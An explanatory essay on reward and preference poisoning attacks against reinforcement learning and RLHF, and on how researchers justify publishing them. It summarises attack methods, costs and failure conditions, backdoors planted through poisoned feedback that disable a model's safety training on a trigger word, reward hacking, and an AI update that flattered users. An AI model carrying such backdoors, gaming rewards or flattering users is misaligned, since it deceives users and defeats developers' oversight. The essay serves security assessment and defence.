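# Publishing attacks on reinforcement learning: dual-use norms and how researchers justify reward poisoning papers

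## Reward poisoning and why publishing an attack is dual-use

Reward poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system that learns from rewards. The attacker alters the rewards during training, and the system learns the behaviour the attacker prefers. Researchers describe such attacks openly, and the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, accepted papers on reward poisoning in 2020 and again in 2026. The research is called dual-use because a published attack can help both people who want to corrupt a system and people who have to protect one. Authors, reviewers and conference organisers therefore have to decide whether to publish the work at all, whom to tell first and how much of the method to reveal, questions that seldom arise with most machine-learning papers.

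### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that grades the result. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat as its first example. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, is close to random at first, so the temperature swings. Over many rounds, the agent learns that heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone brings more reward, and the policy settles.

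The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount for delay. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35 now. Because the agent takes future rewards into account, a false reward in one state also distorts its estimate of the value of every state that leads there.

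*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who sits between the environment and the agent. At step t the environment produces a reward rₜ, the attacker adds δₜ, and the agent learns from rₜ + δₜ as though the environment had produced it. The attacker wants the agent to learn a target policy. In the paper's running example, the agent stands in a corridor of five positions, where every move gives a reward of −0.1 and the far right end gives a reward of 1. Without an attack, the agent learns to walk right. The attacker wants an agent at the left-most position to keep walking into the wall. A target policy can cover just a few states like this one and leave the agent free everywhere else.

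*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on these systems: the environment and the agent's observations, actions, rewards and policy. Reward poisoning changes the agent's policy, so the damage outlasts the attack, at least until someone retrains the agent on clean rewards. By contrast, an attacker who tampers with a trained agent's observations fools the agent without changing its policy.

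Unlike reward poisoning, reward hacking needs no attacker. The agent finds a way to collect reward that its designers never intended, because the reward they wrote was flawed. For example, if the thermostat's sensor hangs directly above the heater, the agent can get the maximum score by keeping the sensor at 70°F while the rest of the room is freezing.

One real case came close to reward poisoning. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's early diagnosis in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which combined with other changes to weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The account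 mentions no attacker, only that user votes can favour agreeable answers. If a group of users had coordinated their votes, the result would have counted as poisoning.

### A two-action example

The smallest case of reward poisoning has one state and two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 0.6, so an agent that tries both and compares the averages settles on A. An attacker who wants it to settle on B subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever the agent picks A, and leaves the reward for B unchanged. The agent now sees 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it settles on B, which is the right choice given the rewards it observed.

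Suppose training runs for 10,000 rounds and the agent tries A in 50 of them. The attacker changes the reward only in those 50 rounds, or one round in 200. The attack cost, meaning the total change to the rewards, is 50 × 0.6 = 30. The agent loses 0.4 in each of the other 9,950 rounds, a total of 0.4 × 9,950 = 3,980, so it earns 6,020 in true rewards instead of 10,000.

The attack requires little total change to the rewards because the attacker alters them only when the agent strays from the target. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in a general attack. They measure the size of the attack by adding up the absolute differences between true and altered rewards over every step of training, and their attacker leaves the reward unchanged whenever the agent takes the target action.

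The figure of 50 is an assumption about the learner, and the size of the attack depends heavily on it. An agent that kept choosing at random in a tenth of all rounds would still pick A about 500 times. The total change to the rewards would then be 300, and it would keep growing for as long as training ran. Further conditions apply in larger problems, and in some environments no attack can succeed with only a small total change to the rewards.

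### Learning from human comparisons

The reward for a thermostat is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of language models derive a reward from human judgements. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Lambert's account, it starts with a model that can already follow instructions.

Developers first collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Developers then train a separate reward model that scores any answer. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer an answer scoring r₁ to one scoring r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Equal scores give an even split, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73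 percent chance of being preferred. Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Last, developers optimise the policy, which here is the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

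Someone who can corrupt the comparisons can therefore corrupt everything that follows from them. This is called preference poisoning. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) names two forms of it: flipping recorded choices and injecting new data. If annotators have compared two answers 100 times and preferred the first 73 times, an attacker who reverses 24 of those 73 votes changes the count to 49 to 51. A reward model that fits this record will score the second answer slightly higher. Real data sets spread their comparisons over many prompts, and the reward model generalises across them, so the error can reach answers that nobody compared.

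The attacker has less freedom here than in the two-action example, because a comparison records only which answer won and has no number the attacker can set at will. But a single false vote is hard to recognise, because annotators also make mistakes and disagree in good faith. Of the 100 votes above, 27 went against the majority before anyone interfered.

At a later stage, an attacker can also poison rewards in the original sense of the term, by altering the reward model or the code that carries its scores to the training run so that the scores themselves change.

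### Who could have access

Annotators are the obvious candidates to poison rewards, since they produce the preference comparisons. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which a hostile annotator flips preference labels. The trained model then writes unusually long answers whenever a prompt starts with a particular word. Ordinary testing can miss this kind of planted behaviour, called a backdoor, because it appears only when the trigger is present.

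Companies also train systems on feedback from people they have not hired. Zhang and colleagues point out that recommendation systems use clicks, purchases and viewing time as rewards, and a user can fake all of these. Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks soon after its release. Zhang and colleagues do not identify a reward that those users changed, so Tay is better evidence that people will try to corrupt a learning system than that reward poisoning works.

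In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker can do with only an ordinary user's access, which means writing prompts and voting on the model's replies. They first measured an upper limit by giving the attacker direct access to the training data. With 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93 percent of open-ended ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. They then limited the attacker to prompts and votes, and report that this could also plant invented facts, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code.

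The main experiments used simulated feedback and a seven-billion-parameter model, which is small by commercial standards. A tenth of all training data is also far more than one user of a large service would normally supply. In response to this last point, Hillel and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data.

Suppliers of simulators are a more doubtful case. Developers often train robots and other agents in simulated worlds built by others, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite an untrusted simulator whose reward channel is open to tampering as a practical setting for their attack. But many simulators never handle rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that two common robotics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, receive actions and return states, while the developer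 computes the reward elsewhere. They show that a dishonest supplier could still plant a backdoor by interfering with how the simulator carries out the agent's actions, and they triggered one on a physical robot. This is a serious attack on reinforcement learning, but it is not reward poisoning, so when a threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants) includes a simulator, a reviewer should ask whether that simulator handles rewards.

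Other suppliers have more direct access to the reward. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) points to the libraries, configuration files and wrappers (layers of code around an environment) that developers reuse without changing them. Lambert describes a large industry of companies that sell RLHF as a service. A provider that runs the training controls the code, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, singles out outsourced training as an opening for backdoors. A customer who supplies its own comparisons or reward also decides what the model learns, which affects other people if the customer passes the model on.

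### Attack papers and dual use

The harmful and useful contents of an attack paper, one whose main contribution is a new or stronger attack, can rarely be separated. Zhang and colleagues set out a procedure that forces a target policy on an agent. The same analysis shows that no attack can succeed if the size of the false rewards stays below a certain limit, which suggests that designers should give good actions much higher rewards than bad ones. They add that a teacher could use the same mathematics to choose rewards that speed up an agent's learning. Researchers usually justify such papers by the defences they expect to follow, but attackers can use the same theorems.

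Research is dual-use when its results can be used both to cause harm and to protect against it. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) trace "dual-use research of concern" to the life sciences, where it covered work that could be misused for biological warfare, and note that it was later extended to AI. They consider the comparison limited because a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which keeps many people out, whereas an attack that runs on off-the-shelf software costs very little to copy.

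Biology has formal rules for dual-use research. According to ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness agency, the White House approved a policy in July 2026 that replaced the 2024 dual-use research policy. The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, where the consequences for society could be serious. Borderline proposals need a risk-benefit assessment and go to an independent review body. The guidance on publication is milder, with only a suggestion that editors "could consider" stricter review than ordinary peer review. Researchers writing about reward poisoning can borrow the policy's reasoning, but its rules don't apply to them because it covers only life sciences and, even there, leaves most purely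 computational work outside the ban.

"Dual-use" has another meaning in export law, where it refers to goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Happe and colleagues, a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added intrusion software to this category. Researchers and companies objected that the controls hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing information about a vulnerability across borders. The United States declined to implement the original text, and negotiators narrowed it.

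### Full and coordinated disclosure

Software security has dealt with disclosure for longer. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use, often knows of it before the product's maker has a fix. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, describes the finder's options in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* No disclosure keeps all the information private. Limited disclosure reveals the weakness but withholds technical details, such as code that demonstrates the attack, to slow attackers down until a fix is in place. Full disclosure releases everything, including the demonstration code.

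The remaining forms concern timing. In "responsible" disclosure, the finder tells the vendor and sets the publication date. In coordinated disclosure, as CERT/CC defines it, the finder proposes a date and negotiates it with the vendor, sometimes through a third party. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the industry has converged on a 90-day delay. The argument behind these forms is old. Happe and colleagues write that practitioners have defended full disclosure because it forces defenders to act, while vendors and coordinating bodies have wanted time for a patch.

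CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces disclosure to two questions that the finder of a vulnerability keeps asking, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" The second is hard to answer in machine learning. The guide describes a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers that learn by gradient descent, the standard training method. The inventors of gradient descent cannot repair other people's products, and even finding out which products use it is hard.

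An attack through a particular chatbot's feedback buttons is easier to report than a reward poisoning attack on a textbook learning rule, because one company collects the chatbot's votes and can change how it uses them.

Researchers with a working attack have to decide whether to publish it, whom to tell first, and how much detail to include. They can withhold the code, the poisoned data or the corrupted model and still explain who could carry out the attack, what resources they would need, and what it would do to the victim.

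## Stating what the attack needs and where it fails

How much a published attack helps an attacker depends on what the attacker must already have. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) say in the abstract of *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that an attacker can "easily succeed in teaching any target policy" under mild conditions. A few pages later, they assume that the attacker knows every reward and transition probability in the environment, an assumption they describe as standard in the field. The abstract is accurate, but a reviewer who read nothing else would probably overestimate the danger. Readers can weigh the risks of publishing only if the paper states what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and how large those changes must be.

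### How large the false rewards must be

Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the environment and the learning rule and can read everything the agent has learned so far. The only restriction is that the attacker cannot change any single reward by more than a fixed amount, Δ.

Zhang and colleagues study an agent that uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Most of the time, the agent picks the action with the highest entry. If an attacker added Δ to every reward forever, each entry would rise by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an attack that changes each reward by at most Δ can't push an entry further than this from its true value.

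The lower threshold follows from that limit. To make a worse action look better than the best one, the attacker can raise the worse action's value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and lower the best action's value by the same amount, which closes a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). The attack must fail if the true gap is wider, that is, if Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the gap. When the target policy covers several states, the state with the widest gap determines the threshold.

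In the five-position corridor described earlier, γ is 0.9. Walking right from the left-most position is worth about 0.385, and bumping into the wall once before walking right is worth about 0.247. The gap is 0.139, so no attack can keep the agent at the wall with changes below 0.0069. Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack exists whenever Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the gap, which is 0.132 here. The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one, and the theory doesn't settle whether an attack exists between them. In their experiments, attacks limited to changes of 0.1 still worked, so stating 0.132 as the attacker's requirement would make the attack look harder than it is.

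### How long the attack takes

An attack above the upper threshold eventually succeeds, but it can take a very long time. A non-adaptive attack fixes the false rewards in advance, so it depends on the agent coming across them. If the agent explores through occasional random moves, the number of steps this takes may grow exponentially with the number of states. A learner-adaptive attack chooses false rewards based on the agent's current table to lead it to the states that matter, so the time needed can grow only polynomially. As n rises from 10 to 40, for example, 2ⁿ grows from 1,024 to about 1.1 trillion, while n² grows from 100 to 1,600.

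In the corridor, a non-adaptive attack that could change each reward by at most 0.2 left the agent off target for an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000. A learner-adaptive attack with a limit of 1 needed about 30 steps, and a refined version needed 13. The comparison somewhat favors the learner-adaptive attacks, because they could change each reward five times as much. When Zhang and colleagues cut the limit to 0.1, the learner-adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones. The polynomial guarantee also requires that the number of states the attacker cares about grow no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states.

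The fast attack is the paper's most alarming result, but it also needs the most access. Someone who fakes clicks on a shopping site can't read the recommender's internal estimates after every click, so the slow attack is the relevant one for them. Even the slow attack assumes knowledge of the environment that an outsider would have to guess or estimate.

### Environments that resist attack

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider an attack's changes to the rewards acceptably small if their total is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. For example, a total equal to the square root of the number of episodes would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average change per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. If the total grows linearly, the attacker has to keep changing the rewards by the same average amount per episode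 for as long as training runs.

Their theory covers linear Markov decision processes. In these, a list of numbers called features describes each pair of state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features. To find out whether an attacker can impose a given target policy, one solves a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. The solver looks for a false reward function that gives the target policy the widest possible margin, ε, under three conditions:

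- In every state that the target policy visits, the long-run value of the target action exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
- The reward for the target action stays as it was.
- The weights that define the false rewards stay within a fixed size.

If the largest possible ε is positive, the environment is attackable. The attacker then substitutes the false reward only when the agent takes a non-target action, as in the two-action example. The target action now looks best by a clear margin, so a learner whose mistakes become rarer over time will choose other actions less often, and the attacker will have less to change. If the agent kept exploring at a constant rate, the total change to the rewards would grow linearly with time.

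If the largest ε is zero or negative, no false reward function of this kind makes the target policy strictly best. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such an environment intrinsically robust because it protects the learner without any special defence.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has one state and three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Rewards are linear in the features, so the third action's reward is always the average of the other two and can't be higher than both. Whatever the attacker does, an agent that fits a linear model will never rate the third action strictly best, so the largest ε is 0. An attacker could make the third action strictly best for an agent with a separate table entry for each action. Rakhsha and colleagues could prove that a reward attack always exists because, in their setting, the attacker can set the reward of each state and action separately,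 with no limit on the size of the changes.

Calling an environment "robust" slightly overstates what the proof shows. An environment is attackable if every learner of the relevant class is vulnerable to an attack that needs little tampering. To show that an environment is not attackable, it is enough to find one learner that resists, and the proof uses a standard algorithm called LSVI-UCB. A developer who trains with a different algorithm can't assume the same protection. Robustness to false rewards also doesn't help against other attacks. The simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues neither changes nor observes rewards, and it matched or beat earlier backdoor attacks that did.

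### Testing the prediction

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their program on three simulated control tasks. The attacker wanted a car to climb the wrong hill, a running robot to run backwards and a pendulum to hold still at 90 degrees instead of standing upright. None of the tasks is linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to produce an approximate linear description of each one. This training is partly random, so the same task came out vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust environments and attacked each environment for up to 20,000 episodes.

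| Task | Predicted vulnerable: agent learned the attacker's behaviour | Predicted robust: agent did not learn it | Predicted robust: cost did not level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% | 92% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% | 95% |

In the environments predicted to be vulnerable, the amount of poisoning the attacker needed levelled off every time. The predictions are good overall, but they are wrong more often for environments the program classed as robust, where errors matter most to a defender. In the car task, the agent learned the behaviour the attacker wanted in 12 of the 100 environments classed as robust.

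The larger doubt is whether the prediction applies to the original environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that no guarantee may hold there, since the original environment is often non-linear. Yet they conclude that intrinsic robustness is "a strong safeguard" in applied systems. The evidence fits their caution better. If the same task can be classed as both robust and vulnerable, the result applies only to a particular linear description of the task, and a developer who wants to rely on it has to train the agent on that description.

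The attack also has a black-box version, in which the attacker must estimate the environment during the attack. Under further assumptions about the learner and the data, the amount of tampering it needs grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, so doubling the number of episodes multiplies the bound by about 1.7. When the black-box procedure classifies an environment as not attackable, it has only failed to find an attack it could certify, and a different attack might still work.

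### Attackers who know less

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) assume that the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the agent uses or how the environment responds to actions, and has too little memory and computing power to work either out. The attacker sees only the current state, action and reward.

With so little knowledge, the attacker only tries to make the agent perform badly. The two main attacks lead the agent to avoid, or to prefer, randomly chosen actions, which is enough to make it perform badly in most tasks. Xu and colleagues tested them on eight simulated tasks and six learning algorithms, allowing the attacker to change between 0.5 and 20 percent of the training steps. The attacks usually made the best policy the agent found much worse, while changing rewards at random moments mostly had little effect.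 Exceptions included a lunar landing task with one version of deep Q-learning, where the attacks failed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the learner may not have met their assumption that it learns efficiently.

They list as a limitation that their attacks cannot impose a chosen target policy. A 2025 attack by Xu and Singh, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use as their baseline, is also black-box but does aim at a target. Authors who cite a missing capability as a reason a paper is safe to publish should expect someone to supply it within a few years.

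Xu and colleagues' black-box attacker knows little, but it sits between the environment and the agent and can change the reward at any step of training. The term "black-box" is therefore misleading if it suggests an outsider. The changes can also be large. The researchers set the limit on each change above the whole range of the agent's average reward per step, because smaller changes might have had no effect.

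### Poisoned comparisons: the early result

In language models, corrupting the behaviour turned out to be surprisingly harder than corrupting the reward. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who wants to plant a secret word that switches off a model's safety training. The annotator contributes harmful prompts that contain the word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. To simulate this, they altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

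Altering 212 of the comparisons, or 0.5 percent, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the prompt contained the trigger, the smaller reward model scored the safe answer higher in only 42.5 percent of test pairs, down from 73.3 percent. On ordinary prompts, the share stayed at about 74 percent.

The language model trained on those scores was much harder to backdoor. The backdoor appeared reliably only when the annotator altered about 5 percent of the comparisons, roughly 2,100. At 3 percent, it appeared if the developers ran the reinforcement learning stage for two passes over the data instead of one, or if the attacker limited the attack to one topic, in this case murder. Rando and Tramèr called the rates needed to affect the final model "likely impractical". Users never interact with the reward model, so an author who gave only the 0.5 percent figure for that model would overstate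 the attack by a factor of about ten.

This is partly because the annotators' labels train only the reward model. The language model then learns from answers it writes itself, which the attacker can't choose. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the training method tolerates false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

Several of the experiment's assumptions favoured the attacker, including that the developers used the same prompts in both stages and that nobody checked the labels. But the answers came from an existing data set, so the attacker couldn't tailor prompts to the model under attack.

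### What later work has changed

Later work has lowered the 5 percent figure for some training methods and attackers, but not for others. The clearest drop came with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, removing the stage that had protected it. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked DPO using the same Anthropic comparisons. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, a Llama 2 model with 0.5 percent of its comparisons poisoned at random scored 2.26. When the attacker chose the most influential 0.5 percent instead, the model scored 3.42, almost exactly the same as with 4 percent poisoned at random.

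The attacker needs less poisoned data by choosing the most influential comparisons. To find them, the attacker first trains a copy of the victim's model on the clean data, which requires access to both the model and the data. The chosen comparisons also transfer poorly between models. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, the other two models tested, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent. An annotator at a data company would rarely have both the model and the data, but anyone can get them when a developer trains an openly available model on a public data set. The result also depends on the trigger. Without one, the attacker had to poison a chosen 25 percent of the data to match the effect of poisoning a random 50 percent.

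DPO was harder to poison in a more recent experiment. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker wanted a model to express hostility to AI whenever the topic came up. With 10 percent of the comparisons poisoned, the attack succeeded in 30 percent of trials with a Pythia model and 7 percent with a Qwen model. The results suggest that a preference learned from poisoned comparisons only partly carries over to the answers a model writes. Pathmanathan and colleagues used different goals, models and measures, so neither result refutes the other, but together they show that a poisoning rate means little without the rest of the set-up.

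In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many comparisons an attacker with full knowledge must add to a data set to impose a complete target policy. Their theoretical results suggest that when the target is far from the starting model, DPO stays closer to the starting model under attack than RLHF with a separate reward model does. This seems to contradict the experiments in which DPO was easier to poison, but the attackers have different aims. In the theoretical work, the attacker adds comparisons to change the whole policy, whereas in the experiments the attacker flips labels to plant a response to a trigger.

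*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip in a simplified form of DPO. Training settles where the pulls of all the comparisons balance. Flipping one label shifts that balance by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a setting in DPO training. If the target policy requires a total shift of size L, the attacker must flip at least L/(2β) labels, which is 15 when L = 3 and β = 0.1. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

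This kind of result helps a defender more directly than another successful attack does, but the tests were small. One used 50 comparisons with 7 flips, and another used 401 comparisons with 10 flips. Yang and colleagues also built each test around a set of flips they knew would work, so the tests show that their methods can find an attack where one exists, but how often one exists in practice is still unknown.

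Meanwhile, the range of possible attackers has widened. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds new comparisons to the training data instead of flipping existing ones, to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen subject. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker had only an ordinary user's prompts and votes. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) extends the threat to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check on the answer replaces human preference. There too, a small amount of poisoned training data planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The judgement that preference poisoning is impractical therefore holds for the attacker and training method that Rando and Tramèr tested, and an author can't cite it as evidence about others.

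### The same mathematics for teaching

These calculations do not depend on the attacker's motives. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) studied how an interested party can use limited incentives to get an agent to follow a chosen policy. Rakhsha and colleagues present their work as an attack but keep "policy teaching" in the title. They note that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with the adversary as the teacher.

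An attacker and a teacher who alter rewards solve the same problem. They minimise ‖R − R̄‖, the distance between the altered rewards R and the true rewards R̄, while ensuring that the target policy beats every other policy by some margin. Solving this directly is impractical even for small environments, because ten states and four actions give more than a million policies to compare. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that both need only compare the target with the policies that differ from it in a single state, of which there are 30 in this example.

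Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who wants an agent to avoid certain actions, for example because they are unsafe, and will accept any policy that does so. The attack is the special case in which only one policy is acceptable. They prove that even an approximate solution to the designer's more relaxed problem is NP-hard to find, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For the attack, they give an efficient algorithm that comes close to the best solution. The designer's problem is harder because it requires searching through a huge number of acceptable policies, whatever the designer's intentions. A teacher who already knows exactly which policy to teach can use the attacker's fast method.

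People who design rewards can use the same optimisation, so withholding it would keep it from them too. Reward poisoning is an attack because someone changes rewards that belong to someone else. The parts of a paper that explain how to gain access to a particular system's rewards therefore deserve the closest look.

### What to report

The table sets five of the attacks side by side.

| Attack | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows | Reported cost | Where it failed |
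|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, learner-adaptive | The reward at every step | Environment, learning rule and the agent's current estimates | About 30 steps off target in the corridor | Changes below a proven threshold |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, white-box | The reward at every step | Environment and its features | Sublinear total change | Most environments with no positive margin |
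| Xu and colleagues | The reward at every step, within a budget | Current state, action and reward | 0.5 to 20% of steps | Some pairings of task and algorithm |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels, before training | How the training pipeline works | About 5% of comparisons | Lower rates, with some exceptions |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels, before training | The model and the clean data | 0.5% of comparisons | Much weaker without a trigger |

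Papers measure what an attack requires in different units, so the figures are easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues use "attack cost" for the number of steps on which the agent has not yet adopted the target policy, so an attack with a very low cost by this definition may change the rewards by very large amounts. An author should say which quantity the paper measures and give absolute numbers as well as percentages. Half a percent of the Anthropic data was 212 comparisons, but half a percent of ten million comparisons would be 50,000, and it matters whether one annotator could supply that many.

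The author should state where the attacker gains access and how long they must keep it. Someone who submits labels once, before training, runs a different risk of discovery from someone who has to intercept rewards for weeks. When describing what the attacker must know, the author should include whatever went into preparing the attack. The poisoned comparisons chosen by Pathmanathan and colleagues look like any others in the data set, but choosing them required a full training run on the clean data.

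A paper should be equally precise about the systems it tested, giving the model or task, its size, whether the feedback came from people or a simulation, and whether the attack affected the final system or only a component such as the reward model. All the experiments described here took place in the researchers' own training runs, on simple simulated tasks or on language models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They show what attacks can do in those settings, but a claim about a deployed product would need evidence from that product's own training process.

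Failures need the most careful wording, because a defender may rely on them. Below the lower threshold of Zhang and colleagues, no attack on rewards alone can impose the target policy on the learner they describe, so a designer can rely on that limit. Xu and colleagues failed at the lunar landing task, which shows only that their two attacks did not work there. An author should say whether a failure means that no attack can work under the stated conditions or only that the attacks tested did not.

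## The reasons authors give for publishing

Authors usually defend the decision to publish an attack in an ethics statement, the part of a paper meant for discussing its possible harms. Conferences also call it an impact or broader impact statement. Some authors argue their case carefully there, some write a sentence or two, and many mention no harm at all.

Rathbun and colleagues, who planted a backdoor through a manipulated simulator in 2026, earlier published two backdoor attacks that do change rewards. One of these, from 2025, keeps the false rewards within the range the agent normally sees, which makes them very hard to spot. The researchers concede in their impact statement that a sufficiently capable adversary could replicate the method against a real system. They hope others will find ways to detect such attacks and advise developers to isolate training systems so that outsiders have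 little access.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write, without mentioning misuse, that their findings and attack algorithm could inspire learning systems that resist reward poisoning. They are right, but the convex program a defender can use to check whether an environment resists a target policy also gives an attacker the false rewards to use when it does not.

Rathbun and colleagues make the more candid statement, but their paper offers defenders less. They report that no existing defence applies directly to their attack, whereas Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give designers a test they can run. Rathbun and colleagues' concession is also quite general. They present it as true of "any adversarial attack paper", and in that statement they don't discuss who could carry out the attack or what access it would take. They had written almost the same sentence in 2024.

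### Eleven papers compared

The table below covers eleven papers. Five present attacks on rewards or preferences: the two by Rathbun and colleagues, and those by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues.

The other six papers are about poisoning other kinds of data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the text a language model first learns from. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts an existing model, and *Rapid Poison* (2026) covers safety systems that keep training on data from real use. *ToxicRAG* (2026) covers documents that a model looks up before it answers, *FORGE* (2026) covers sources that AI research agents find, and *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) covers data sets that AI systems use for scientific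 work.

This is a convenience selection of papers. The last six were included because they discuss their own ethics, so the share of papers here with an ethics statement can't be used to estimate the share in the field. The entries on misuse, reasons and warnings are based only on those statements.

| Paper | Statement? | Misuse named? | Reason for publishing | Help for defenders | Warning to anyone? |
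|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | No | – | – | Proof that small enough changes fail | None reported |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Awareness, so that others build defences | Advice to isolate training and detect attacks | None reported |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Awareness, so that others build defences | Advice to isolate training | None reported |
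| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Awareness; similar attacks already public; no complete attack shown | None named | None reported |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Design of robust systems | Test for environments that resist attack | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Template text | No | None | Conditions that rule out an attack | None reported |
| *Rapid Poison*, 2026 | Yes | Implied | Openness leads to stronger defences | None named | Yes, before release |
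| *FORGE*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Defenders need a threat model | A defence, reported with the attack | None reported |
| *Distributed Denial of Science*, 2026 | Yes | Implied | None | None named | None reported |
| *ToxicRAG*, 2026 | Yes | Implied | None | Mitigation findings, promised to maintainers | Planned |
| *Homeopathic Learning*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | The effect occurs naturally; auditors should know of it | None named | None reported |

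An impact statement can be a poor guide to why authors published. Yang and colleagues use the standard wording that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". They give their reason in the conclusion, where they say they want to understand the weakness and motivate algorithms that can withstand it.

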